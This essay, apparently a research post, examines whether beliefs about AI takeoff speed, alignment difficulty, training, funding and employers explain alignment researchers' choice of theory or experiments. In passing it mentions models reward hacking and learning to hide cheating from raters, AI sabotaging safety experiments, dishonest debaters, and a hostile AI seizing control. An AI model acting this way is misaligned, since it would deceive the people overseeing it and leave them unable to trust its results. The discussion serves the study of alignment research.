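In the 2025 discussion, Shlegeris answers that researchers can test for this by deliberately making the training signal worse than necessary, for example with raters who miss obvious bugs, and then checking the code themselves. If the model has learned to exploit the raters' blind spots, the researchers will see it and can try remedies. He thinks the results would probably still hold for models one step more capable, as long as the researchers are thoughtful and none of the AIs are sabotaging the experiments.

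He also believed that reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by cheating on the task, had declined as techniques improved, even though models had become more capable. He based this on anecdotal reports and on graphs such as one from Anthropic. This is weak evidence against Wentworth, because measured cheating would also fall if training taught models to hide it. The experiments with deliberately poor raters are a better test, because the researchers have information that the training signal lacks.

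### Four combinations of belief

People can combine either view of takeoff with either view of difficulty. The table shows which work makes sense for each combination, and which work the simplest version of each explanation predicts people will choose.

| Beliefs | Work that makes sense | Prediction if takeoff belief decides | Prediction if difficulty belief decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, easy alignment | Experiments on each new generation of models | Experiments | Experiments |
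| Slow takeoff, hard alignment | Theory, experiments that look for hidden failures, or a campaign to halt development | Experiments | Theory or a halt |
| Fast takeoff, easy alignment | Testing methods on current models so that they are ready before takeoff starts | Theory | Experiments |
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | Theory, begun early, or a campaign to halt development | Theory | Theory or a halt |

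Only people who expect a slow takeoff but think alignment is hard, or who expect a fast takeoff but think alignment is easy, can help separate the two explanations. A mathematician who expects a fast takeoff and thinks alignment is hard would do theory under either explanation. So would anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky on both points, which makes the best-known example of the common account nearly useless for testing it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't help much either, because they expect more time than MIRI does and also think the problem is more tractable.

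The MIRI contributor is a more useful example. They think alignment is very hard and want a moratorium, but aren't committed to fast takeoff, which fits the difficulty explanation better. But this is one person's account from an online argument, in which they were defending a policy, not explaining how they chose a research agenda.

MIRI's case also shows that believing alignment is hard doesn't necessarily lead someone to work on theory. MIRI can imagine a theory that predicts from an AI's behaviour in training how it will act once it could take over. But it thinks researchers are nowhere near having one, and that the theory could be fully tested only when a superintelligence was actually able to take over. So someone who agrees with MIRI about difficulty could reasonably decide that theory needs several generations of work, and spend their own career trying to gain that time.

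### Difficulty as a mediator

The four combinations separate beliefs about takeoff from beliefs about difficulty, but a person may think alignment is hard because they expect a fast takeoff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On AGI Ruin* that if one group's success means others can soon build AGI too, people must solve alignment quickly as well as on the first try, which could make a hard but solvable problem nearly impossible. That time pressure comes from competitors, but a fast takeoff would also create it.

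*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a blog post, names alignment difficulty as its author's biggest disagreement with MIRI. The author is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas needed for alignment, and hopes that roughly human-level AI tools with short-term goals can help defend people against more dangerous AIs. They guess that MIRI would reject this because it expects a large leap in capabilities, after which an AI could conquer the world before anyone had time to set up the defences. If that guess is right, the apparent disagreement about difficulty is partly a disagreement about takeoff.

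Beliefs about difficulty would then be a mediator. If beliefs about takeoff speed affect which agenda researchers choose by changing how hard alignment looks, comparing only researchers who agree about difficulty would hide that effect.

Such a comparison can even make the effect appear reversed. In the invented example below, 100 researchers expect a fast takeoff and 100 expect a slow one. Half of each group have mathematical training. Everyone who expects a fast takeoff or has mathematical training thinks alignment is hard, and the other 50 researchers think it is easy. Of those with mathematical training, 80% do theory. Of those without it, 40% do theory if they think alignment is hard and 20% if they think it is easy.

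| Invented example | Think alignment is hard | Of whom do theory | Think alignment is easy | Of whom do theory | All who do theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expect fast takeoff | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | – | 60% |
| 100 expect slow takeoff | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50% |

In this example, expecting a fast takeoff raises the share of people who do theory by 10 percentage points, because it convinces the non-mathematicians that alignment is hard. But among people who think alignment is hard, those who expect a fast takeoff do theory 20 points less often than those who expect a slow one. Everyone in that group who expects a slow takeoff is a mathematician, because only mathematical training gave people with that expectation a reason to think alignment was hard, and mathematicians mostly do theory anyway. An analyst who looked only at that group would wrongly conclude that expecting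 a fast takeoff pushes people away from theory.

Difficulty could instead be a confounder. Someone might decide that alignment is very hard, take up theory for that reason, and later come to expect a fast takeoff because they spend their time with others who do. Beliefs about difficulty and takeoff speed could also share an origin. A commenter under Herd's post traces MIRI's confidence to a specific set of beliefs about how any powerful mind must work. Someone who thinks intelligence has a simple core that an AI either has or lacks may expect capability to jump when an AI acquires it, and may also expect to learn little from experiments on AIs without it. In either case, it would be right to hold difficulty constant.

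Dated records could help distinguish these cases. If difficulty is a mediator, people should first change their minds about takeoff, then about difficulty, and then change their work. If it is a confounder, their view of difficulty should come first, and later changes in their takeoff view should not affect their work. News that bears on only one of the beliefs would be especially useful. For example, steady, predictable improvements from one model to the next are evidence about takeoff but little evidence about whether training hides scheming. If theorists who found these improvements convincing became more hopeful about alignment and moved into experiments, that would suggest difficulty is a mediator.

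Interviewers could also ask researchers to suppose that takeoff will take three weeks, and then three years, and to say in each case how likely alignment is to succeed and what they would work on. Some answers to the first question already exist. Shlegeris's estimate of the risk falls by a factor of three with a three-year window, and Shah's 2019 estimate was far higher for a sudden jump. Takeoff speed affects how dangerous AI looks to both of them, although neither named a project of his own that he would change. Yudkowsky's dragon is as dangerous after a decade as after a day, so takeoff speed can't affect his choice of agenda much by changing how difficult he thinks alignment is.

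## Academic training, comparative advantage and tractability

Researchers may also choose an agenda because they are good at that kind of work, and justify the choice afterwards. On this account, a mathematician proves theorems and an engineer trains models, whatever they believe about takeoff or the difficulty of alignment. Each follows their comparative advantage by choosing the work they do best relative to others.

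The arguments about takeoff give this explanation some support, because people can use either view of takeoff to justify theory or experiments. Something else then has to settle the choice, and skills are a good candidate because they take years to acquire, while a researcher can quickly find an argument for an agenda.

### From training to agenda

Chris Olah seems to have developed his skills before choosing an alignment agenda. He was explaining and visualising neural networks on his blog in 2014, before interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, became a standard alignment agenda. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which treats the same kind of research as safety work. However, he was already writing about AI safety by 2016, so concern about safety may have guided his work earlier than this sequence suggests.

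Vanessa Kosoy trained in mathematics and works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn, which she hopes will support guarantees about how such agents behave. Her training suits this agenda very well. But Neel Nanda also trained in mathematics, and he went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind that runs interpretability experiments on language models. Studying mathematics prepared both of them for technical work, but it didn't determine which kind they would do.

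The link between training and choice of agenda is tighter for people with rarer skills. PIBBSS, a research group that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, has supported Adam Shai, who applies computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to the inside of neural networks. It has also supported the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who proposes using tort law to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. An engineer would not have chosen Weil's agenda, whatever their forecast about takeoff.

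People at PIBBSS also explained their choice of methods in a 2024 forum thread about a $25,000 grant to the group. One of its founders wrote that she wasn't entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen intriguing theoretical projects that never produced anything usable, and concluded that it is hard to tell from theory alone whether theoretical work is making progress. She therefore wanted about 10–15% of the group's fellows to do experimental machine learning. The research director said he preferred quick feedback from existing AI systems partly because of his own experience with language models and partly because of his reading of the history of science. Neither gave a takeoff forecast as the reason, but they were describing an organisation's strategy to potential donors, not explaining why they entered the field.

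### What it costs scientists to change direction

Studies of other sciences suggest that researchers are reluctant to move to unfamiliar topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to change topics. He used grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for research on a narrow subject. For each competition, he measured how similar the subject was to a scientist's earlier publications and recorded whether the scientist applied. When scientists pass up money for an unfamiliar topic but compete for similar sums on a familiar one, their choices show how much more money they would need to switch.

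*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, reported that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common amount of change in Myers's data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. Familiarity with a topic also mattered much more than the size of the prize. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a topic in the top percentile for similarity to a scientist's past work affected applications roughly 100 times as much as one at the 80th percentile.

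In an online appendix, Myers illustrates how small these changes of direction can be with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, while a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about average in similarity. The scientist would want about four times as much expected grant funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year. These projects all develop vaccines in monkeys, so they differ far less than a proof about idealised agents differs from an experiment on a language model.

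Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their research moved closer to the competition's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. If takeoff beliefs work like other incentives, a modest change in forecast might have only a small, temporary effect on an established researcher's agenda.

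The dollar figures don't carry over to alignment. Biomedical scientists often own pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas a theorist needs very little. The NIH also uses these competitions partly to fund topics that scientists have neglected, so the topics may be unusually unattractive. Myers measured the cost of changing direction for scientists with established records, while many people in a young field like alignment are choosing their first agenda. Some alignment researchers also believe that the wrong choice could contribute to human extinction, which is a stronger reason to switch than most grants offer. The general finding probably still carries over, because specialised knowledge and personal taste make switching hard in any field.

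Career rewards may matter as well as skills. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts that mention two or more chemicals. They treated each pair of chemicals in an article as a link and checked whether anyone had published it before. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones, 12.4% linked two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

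Articles that introduced a new chemical received 12.90 citations on average, compared with 8.38 for those that only repeated known links. A scientist who wanted to maximise citations should therefore try a new chemical only if that is at least 65% as likely to succeed as repeating a known link (8.38 ÷ 12.90). If the safe project works 80% of the time, the risky one has to work at least 52% of the time. Foster and colleagues thought the real gap in success rates was probably wider, which would make repetition the better choice for most careers. They couldn't observe failed projects directly, because failures rarely get published.

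This is weaker evidence than Myers's that training influences researchers' choices, because Foster and colleagues measured what was new to the field, and a project can be new to the field but familiar to the researcher. It could even count against the simplest version of the explanation. If experiments on language models produce publishable results more reliably than agent foundations does, career pressure would push some mathematicians out of the theoretical work that suits them best.

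The closest comparison comes from machine learning. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. At the end of 2012, the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, set off a rapid shift to deep learning. Bao and colleagues scored each researcher's persistence each year from 0 to 100 by how closely the text of their new papers resembled that of their old ones. The average was only about 41, so most researchers changed topics or methods a good deal.

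In one of the study's main models, which adjusts for past performance and collaborators, 10 extra points of persistence after the shift were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but also with a citation rank about 2 percentile points lower. Before the shift, persistence had almost no relationship with citations. Researchers who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt. A researcher could therefore keep publishing steadily and miss the signs that their expertise was losing value. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of persistence from every other difference between researchers, but it concerns a field that changes about as quickly as alignment does.

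### The charge of choosing what is tractable

A problem is tractable if a researcher can expect to make progress on it. In the thread about the PIBBSS grant, one participant accused researchers of choosing work for its tractability and presenting it as important. The dispute began when another participant wrote that a slow takeoff would make alignment much easier, and that all the prominent approaches therefore relied on takeoff being slow, even though people had mostly stopped trying to find out how fast it would be. He expected developers to use these easier methods even if agent foundations made good progress. He thought people would probably be fine if takeoff was slow, and would die if it was fast.

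The accuser replied that anyone who justifies alignment work by assuming a slow takeoff has a moral duty to admit that they are really discussing it because it seems tractable, not because it is important.

The first participant agreed that researchers should state what their work assumes, and said that doing so would have saved him a lot of confusion. But he thought the wording was unfair to people who expect a slow takeoff, and said his own research didn't depend on either speed. A third participant objected that the accusation was unlikely to make anyone reason better. In this participant's view, people who expect a slow takeoff are usually either uncertain and trying to say so, or convinced that their work is tractable and important, so few would make the confession.

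Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about why any particular researcher chose their work. The accusation also covers researchers with different reasoning. Some think either speed is possible and focus on the scenario in which they can do some good, while others want to run experiments anyway and assume a slow takeoff to defend them.

The first kind can be entirely rational. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for preparing for a fast takeoff even if it is unlikely, and the same argument applies to a slow one. A researcher who thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely should still run experiments that help only in that case if nothing she could do would help much in a fast one.

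Her takeoff belief still matters, because she should change her work if she came to think a slow takeoff was unlikely enough. The second kind of researcher would carry on and look for another justification. Both would defend their experiments in the same way today, so it is more useful to ask what would make them stop.

The funder who made the grant also helps run a training programme for alignment researchers. He said takeoff speed mattered less to his decisions than when AGI arrives, or whether AI undergoes a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capability after which existing alignment methods no longer work. He wasn't sure what to work on if takeoff was fast. It might require a provable design that works the first time, or the same research done faster. He thought agent foundations would be most useful if progress towards AGI stalled for a long time. It could also help if governments halted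 work on superintelligence while AI systems tried to solve alignment, because people would need some theory to judge the AIs' answers. The participant who had started the dispute found the argument about a halt the most persuasive case for agent foundations, but he wanted to delay research that takes a long time to produce results until people knew they had the extra time.

### How successful experiments could change takeoff beliefs

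If skills determine which agenda a researcher chooses, working on that agenda may then shape her beliefs about takeoff speed. This could produce the usual correlation between agendas and beliefs even if nobody chose an agenda because of those beliefs. An engineer who joins an experimental team because she can write training code may come to expect gradual progress, especially if she can usually fix the methods that fail. A theorist who is stuck on a problem for years and then solves it in a week may find sudden jumps easier to imagine.

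Some of this is ordinary learning from evidence. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that fast and slow takeoff are equally likely. She expects a surprising jump in 5% of training runs if takeoff will be fast, and in none if it will be slow. If she then sees 20 runs without a jump, which has a 36% chance of happening if takeoff will be fast (0.95²⁰), she should lower her probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 26%.

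But a theorist who reads about the same 20 runs should make the same change. If the engineer becomes more confident than he does, either she has seen something the published results leave out, or she is giving too much weight to what she sees every day. And if jumps begin only once AI can automate AI research, both worlds would look smooth until then, so the 20 runs shouldn't change her estimate.

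She also has a motive to believe in a slow takeoff, since her experiments are more likely to matter in one. The theorist has a similar motive to believe that experiments won't be enough. These motives are hard to detect from outside, because people who deceive themselves about their reasons sincerely believe the reasons they report. The PIBBSS research director's account supports only part of the mechanism. He credits experience with language models for his preference for quick experiments, but he doesn't say that it changed his view of takeoff.

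If daily work shapes beliefs about takeoff speed, it should do so even in people who took a job for an unrelated reason, such as living near its office. Those who run experiments should drift towards the slow view over the following years, and those who do theory should drift away from it. If both groups keep the beliefs they arrived with, daily work probably has little effect.

### Retraining, and good reasons to choose by fit

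Training can't easily explain the choices of people who learn new skills to pursue an agenda. Steven Byrnes, for example, was a physicist who taught himself neuroscience to work on alignment. Neuroscience might still have suited him, since physicists learn technical subjects quickly. But if any subject a person manages to learn counts as a good fit, then fit can account for every choice, and the explanation becomes much harder to test. A fair test would record people's skills before they entered the field and check how well those skills predicted their agendas.

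Choosing an agenda by fit also doesn't show that a researcher's stated reasons are false. People do more good on an agenda if they are good at the work, so skills belong in the same calculation as takeoff beliefs. In the invented example from the discussion of leverage, one more theorist was worth 10 units in a fast takeoff and 1 in a slow one, while one more experimenter was worth 1 unit in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one. The table below adjusts those values for how productive different people are at each kind of work.

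| Invented example | Productivity at theory | Productivity at experiments | Should do theory if the chance of a fast takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 100% | 100% | above 10% |
| Mathematician | 100% | 20% | anything at all |
| Engineer | 20% | 100% | above 64% |
| Engineer who has retrained | 50% | 100% | above 27% |

If everyone put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40%, the mathematician should do theory and the untrained engineer should run experiments. Training would then predict their agendas perfectly, and both would have chosen well. The engineer should move to theory if she became 80% confident of a fast takeoff, while the mathematician should do theory whatever she believed about takeoff speed.

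The last row shows how a takeoff belief could also lead someone to retrain. At 40%, the engineer has no reason to do theory with her present skills, but she would have one if she were half as productive at it as a specialist. Retraining might therefore be worth the time, and her new training would then mediate the effect of her takeoff belief on her agenda.

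## Funding, employers, access to frontier models and research communities

Even a researcher who can do both theory and experiments needs a salary, and most experimenters need models that somebody else built. Whoever supplies the money or the models can therefore influence which agenda a researcher chooses, whatever that researcher believes about takeoff speed.

Funding most clearly explains a researcher's choice of agenda when the researcher has no view of takeoff. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sets out to recruit such people. It plans to break alignment schemes down into well-defined problems in existing fields and pay experts who don't yet work on alignment to solve them. One such problem comes from research on debate between AI systems, where a dishonest AI can sometimes produce a misleading argument in polynomial time that an honest AI would need exponential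 time to refute. For example, if the dishonest AI needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n* and the honest AI needs 2ⁿ, then at *n* = 50 the dishonest AI needs 2,500 steps and the honest AI needs about a million billion.

A complexity theorist who has never heard of takeoff can look for debate rules that close this gap. If she would have stayed in cryptography without a grant, funding caused her to choose this agenda.

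### What the main funders ask for

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders, estimates that it gave the field $400 million in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the next funder listed, and will give $1 billion in 2026. Many of the digest's figures are best guesses, and they include policy and training as well as research. Technical alignment gets far less. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder.

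Open Philanthropy then planned to spend about $40 million in five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The call lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favourites. Seven are experimental, such as searching for jailbreaks or studying models that pretend to be aligned during training. The eighth combines mathematics and experiments to estimate, from a model's internal structure, how often it will misbehave in ways too rare to find by sampling. Open Philanthropy held proposals in three areas to a higher standard, including conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

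UK AISI's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately picked areas the safety community underrates. *Our priority research areas* lists 11 of them, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The last is AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they attempt it.

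The table gives a rough sorting of the topics in both calls.

| Call | Total | Size of grants | Mainly theoretical topics | Mixed | Mainly experimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | about $40 million | $50,000 to $5 million | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 | 17 |
| UK AISI, 2025–26 | over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 5 of 11 (45%) | 2 | 4 |

A theorist therefore had many more obvious openings at AISI. Funding could be split differently from topics, because one large experimental grant can cost as much as several small theoretical ones. Open Philanthropy also paid for theory-led work outside the topics favoured in the call. In January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), it recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how a model's training data and design shape its behaviour.

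UK AISI's alignment fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and announced 60 grants in February 2026. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives examples ranging from economic theory to system-building. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026), one of the fund's backers, describes a project by Zhijing Jin that would use game theory to give provable guarantees about groups of AI agents.

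Both funders say that their lists partly reflect what their own staff know. Open Philanthropy wrote that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators were familiar with. UK AISI said it covered some areas in more detail because its teams and collaborators had worked on them, which is why many of its alignment questions concern debate and similar methods. A grantmaker's background can therefore influence the agenda of a researcher with a different background.

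Funders also influence projects after the first application. UK AISI says shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project spent four weeks revising their proposals with a sponsor. It pays grants monthly, once researchers report on agreed milestones, so a researcher who changed her mind about takeoff halfway through would still have a financial reason to finish. Coefficient Giving often finds projects itself instead of waiting for applications. On its *Coefficient Giving* page, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists pitching neglected work to potential grantees as a task for trainees who join the funder's technical team.

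Funders' influence has limits. Leaders at a February 2026 summit on existential risk broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding AI safety back. If they are right, a strong researcher can take an agenda rejected by one funder to another. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to over $5 million. But a researcher whose work appeals only to Coefficient Giving would struggle to replace its funding.

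### What each agenda needs

Access to models can restrict the choice further.

| What the researcher needs | What it makes possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Proofs and conceptual analysis | Agent foundations, the complexity theory of debate |
| A commercial interface | Sending prompts to a frontier model and studying its answers | Jailbreaks, tests of whether a model has stable preferences |
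| Open weights | Reading and changing a model's internal workings, and retraining it | Interpretability, hidden backdoors |
| A laboratory's own training runs | Changing how a company trains its frontier model | Finding where in training a fault arises |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, record what happens inside it as it answers, alter those internal signals, or train it further. Outsiders can therefore create the faults they want to study. In one experiment AISI proposes, a red team trains misaligned goals into a model. A second team, which doesn't know how the first did it, applies an alignment method, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. With open weights, a university group can do both teams' work itself.

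Access to a model's weights isn't enough to learn how training shaped its behavior, because developers often keep the training data and intermediate versions private. Suppose a frontier model cheats on 5% of coding tasks at the end of its training. To find out why, researchers could repeat the training from a version saved before the cheating began, change how they reward the model, and see whether it cheats again. Outsiders can do this with a small model they trained themselves, but only the developer and people it gives access to can do it with the frontier model.

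Grants can make up for some of this. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to frontier models and rented computers, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* promises computing power for experiments usually beyond academics' reach. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test their training method at a meaningful scale, and without that help a project like theirs might have stayed closer to theory. But a grant doesn't entitle an outsider to see a company's unreleased models. Some employers provide better access. AISI, for example, tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models.

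How much a researcher expects to lose by working outside an AI company depends on how fast she expects takeoff to be. Suppose the best open models are six months behind the frontier. If each generation of models takes six months to develop, she is one generation behind, and if progress is fairly continuous, much of what she learns should carry over to frontier models. If each generation takes a week, she is 26 generations behind. Someone who expects that has a good reason either to join an AI company or to choose work that needs no models. A belief in fast takeoff could therefore lead an engineer to run experiments at an AI company and a mathematician to prove theorems at a university.

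### Employers and colleagues

An employer often decides a researcher's agenda. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out foundational research, so a theorist who joins the teams carrying it out will probably have to work on something else. AISI's alignment team chose to start with honesty, partly because it considers honesty more tractable than other parts of alignment. Researchers can therefore take on either agenda by accepting a job for its salary or location.

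Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions, and understanding how a model works internally may help researchers make it more efficient. A company can therefore hire for these agendas even if its managers have no settled opinion about takeoff.

A newcomer can also pick up an agenda and a takeoff view together. For example, a student might take a summer fellowship because a friend recommended it. Her supervisor suggests an experiment that builds on his own. At lunch, people discuss essays arguing that takeoff will be gradual and that experiments are useful if it is. Her well-informed colleagues ask her to defend her view only when she disagrees. When the group hires her a year later, she can explain coherently how her takeoff belief justifies her agenda, although she started the experiment before she held the belief.

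This could happen in several communities. Readers debating a February 2026 survey of safety leaders named one cluster around effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. They named others around MIRI, Anthropic, academic machine learning, campaigns to pause AI, and research on how many AIs and institutions interact. MIRI's public argument combines a fast transition to superintelligence, the extreme difficulty of alignment and a call to halt development, so newcomers there encounter all three ideas together. One reader thought the Anthropic cluster favoured racing more than the Constellation one did, but doubted that people in the Anthropic cluster shared a single worldview. Inferring someone's beliefs about takeoff from their employer would therefore be unreliable.

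People may resemble their colleagues because they joined a group that already agreed with them, or because the group changed their minds. In the argument over the survey, a critic complained that the summit's organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one set of ideas and then given them memos promoting it. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the questions beforehand and had probably answered the survey before reading most of the memos. If so, the invitations would explain more of the agreement than the memos would.

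A training programme could help separate the effect of beliefs on agenda choice from the effect of mentors by recording applicants' beliefs about takeoff before it assigns mentors. Suppose two applicants with similar views would be equally happy with a theorist or an experimenter, and they get different mentors only because one mentor has run out of places. If many such pairs later did different work and also disagreed about takeoff, the mentors would probably have caused much of the difference.

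Shared views also make a large sample of researchers less informative. If four offices have 25 people each, and differences between offices account for half of the variation in takeoff beliefs, a standard correction divides the 100 answers by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.5, or 13. The sample then gives about as much information on the average belief as eight independent people would. A correlation between the offices' beliefs and their agendas would rest on only four groups, and a single influential founder could explain both the beliefs and the agenda of any one office.

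### Whether funders pass on a takeoff belief

Funders' beliefs about takeoff could influence the agendas of researchers who don't share them. Suppose a funder that expects a slow takeoff pays for 80 experimental projects and 20 theoretical ones, but would pay for 50 of each if it expected a fast takeoff. If researchers take whatever grants are available, the funder's belief determines the agendas of 30 of them. A questionnaire about the researchers' own beliefs might show no connection with their work, even though the funder's belief had partly determined that work.

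There is little public evidence that the main funders base their grants on beliefs about takeoff speed. Open Philanthropy comes closest to stating a takeoff assumption, in a footnote about fundamental research, which can take decades to become useful. It argues that such research may still be finished in time if AI takes many years to become dangerously superhuman, or if society slows development down. If AI keeps advancing quickly, AI assistants could do much of the research, and work done now would give them a starting point. Open Philanthropy therefore has a reason to fund this research at either speed. The first half of the argument also reverses the common account of the field by treating slow takeoff as a reason to fund theory.

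Open Philanthropy's wider motivations for the call contain a weaker assumption about takeoff speed. It wants methods for AI agents near human level, which it thinks might be able to automate most knowledge work within a few years. It worries about what happens if people deploy these agents widely and give them important roles. Such deployment is most likely if some time passes before far more capable systems arrive. But Open Philanthropy also wants methods that would work on superintelligence, partly because human-level AI could speed up AI research, and it doesn't estimate the probability of either a slow or a fast takeoff.

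UK AISI's case for theory depends mainly on how hard it thinks alignment is. It says that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI, that experiments on current models may provide too little assurance, and that a full formal proof of safety may be unrealistic. It therefore wants proofs that a training method will produce a desired result, such as honest answers, if developers give it enough good data, training time and computing power. It also wants experiments to check whether the theory fits real models. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* likewise calls for formal guarantees in addition to observation.

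Even these guarantees would usually allow a small rate of error. An AI that gives a false answer once in 1,000 times will give about 1,000 false answers in a million. That may be tolerable if the errors fall at random, but not if a capable AI can choose where to put them. This problem would remain however long takeoff lasted. UK AISI reports that two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, also praise provable guarantees. Lincoln says solutions must withstand optimisation pressure, and Goldwasser says AI is an attractive target for attack, but neither mentions the speed of takeoff.

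Funders' beliefs about timelines are easier to find than their beliefs about takeoff speed. Coefficient Giving has a team for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to its staff profile of Claire Zabel. Its call for AI governance research offers to fund studies of takeoff speeds, which suggests that it regards the question as open. It tells applicants that familiarity with its perspective will probably improve their chances, although it expects many strong applicants to disagree with it. Applicants still have an incentive to justify their projects in the funder's terms, so their proposals are poor evidence of why they chose the work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists aims for 11 funders, and none of those aims mentions takeoff speed.

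AI companies also sometimes fund research unlike their own. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that independent teams need to test different assumptions and approaches. A company that expects gradual progress could therefore run experiments itself and pay outsiders to work on theory as a hedge.

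Researchers also choose their employers and funders. An engineer might join an AI company because she expects a slow takeoff and wants to study each new model. Her belief would then influence her agenda through her job. If she would have taken the job whatever she believed about takeoff, her employer could explain her agenda instead.

Unexpected changes in funding could help distinguish these cases. In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but by August AISI thought it unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Researchers who had prepared theoretical proposals lost a likely source of money, presumably for reasons unrelated to their takeoff beliefs. The 41 shortlisted projects that missed out on first-round funding offer another comparison, especially any that reviewers rated almost as highly as the winners. If those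 researchers continued the same work more slowly, money probably affected their pace more than their agenda. If they moved to better-funded topics, it affected their agenda too. The result might not apply to the complexity theorist who had never considered alignment, because people who spent four weeks improving a proposal were probably more attached to the work than she was.

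## What surveys of researchers can and cannot show

The most direct test of whether takeoff beliefs explain agendas would be to ask many alignment researchers how fast they expect takeoff to be and what they work on. No public survey appears to have collected both answers from the same people. Existing surveys cover parts of the problem, such as how estimates of risk vary with timelines, or how views of an intelligence explosion vary with employer.

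### Beliefs about takeoff

The survey question closest to one about takeoff was asked in August 2020. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports that 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers contacted, at organisations including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In one scenario, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

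The middle half of the answers for that scenario ran from 5% to 20%, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt fast takeoff, or, as Clarke and colleagues point out, they may only have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

The scenario also combines a fast takeoff with other conditions. Suppose one researcher thinks 80% of AI catastrophes would follow a fast takeoff, and that a quarter of those would involve a single hostile AI. Another thinks only 20% would follow a fast takeoff, but that all of those would involve a single hostile AI. Both would give the scenario 20%, even though they disagree sharply about takeoff. The organisers also didn't try to connect the answers with agendas. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one organiser explains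 that the team wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, not which interventions they favoured.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) look more directly at the link between researchers' takeoff beliefs and their employers. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of those interviewed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. The academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

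The people closest to experiments on frontier models took an explosion more seriously, which is, if anything, the reverse of what the common account would suggest. But Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in general, and possibly few of them had worked on alignment. A person can also take an explosion seriously without expecting a fast one. One company researcher thought that AI was already improving itself gradually.

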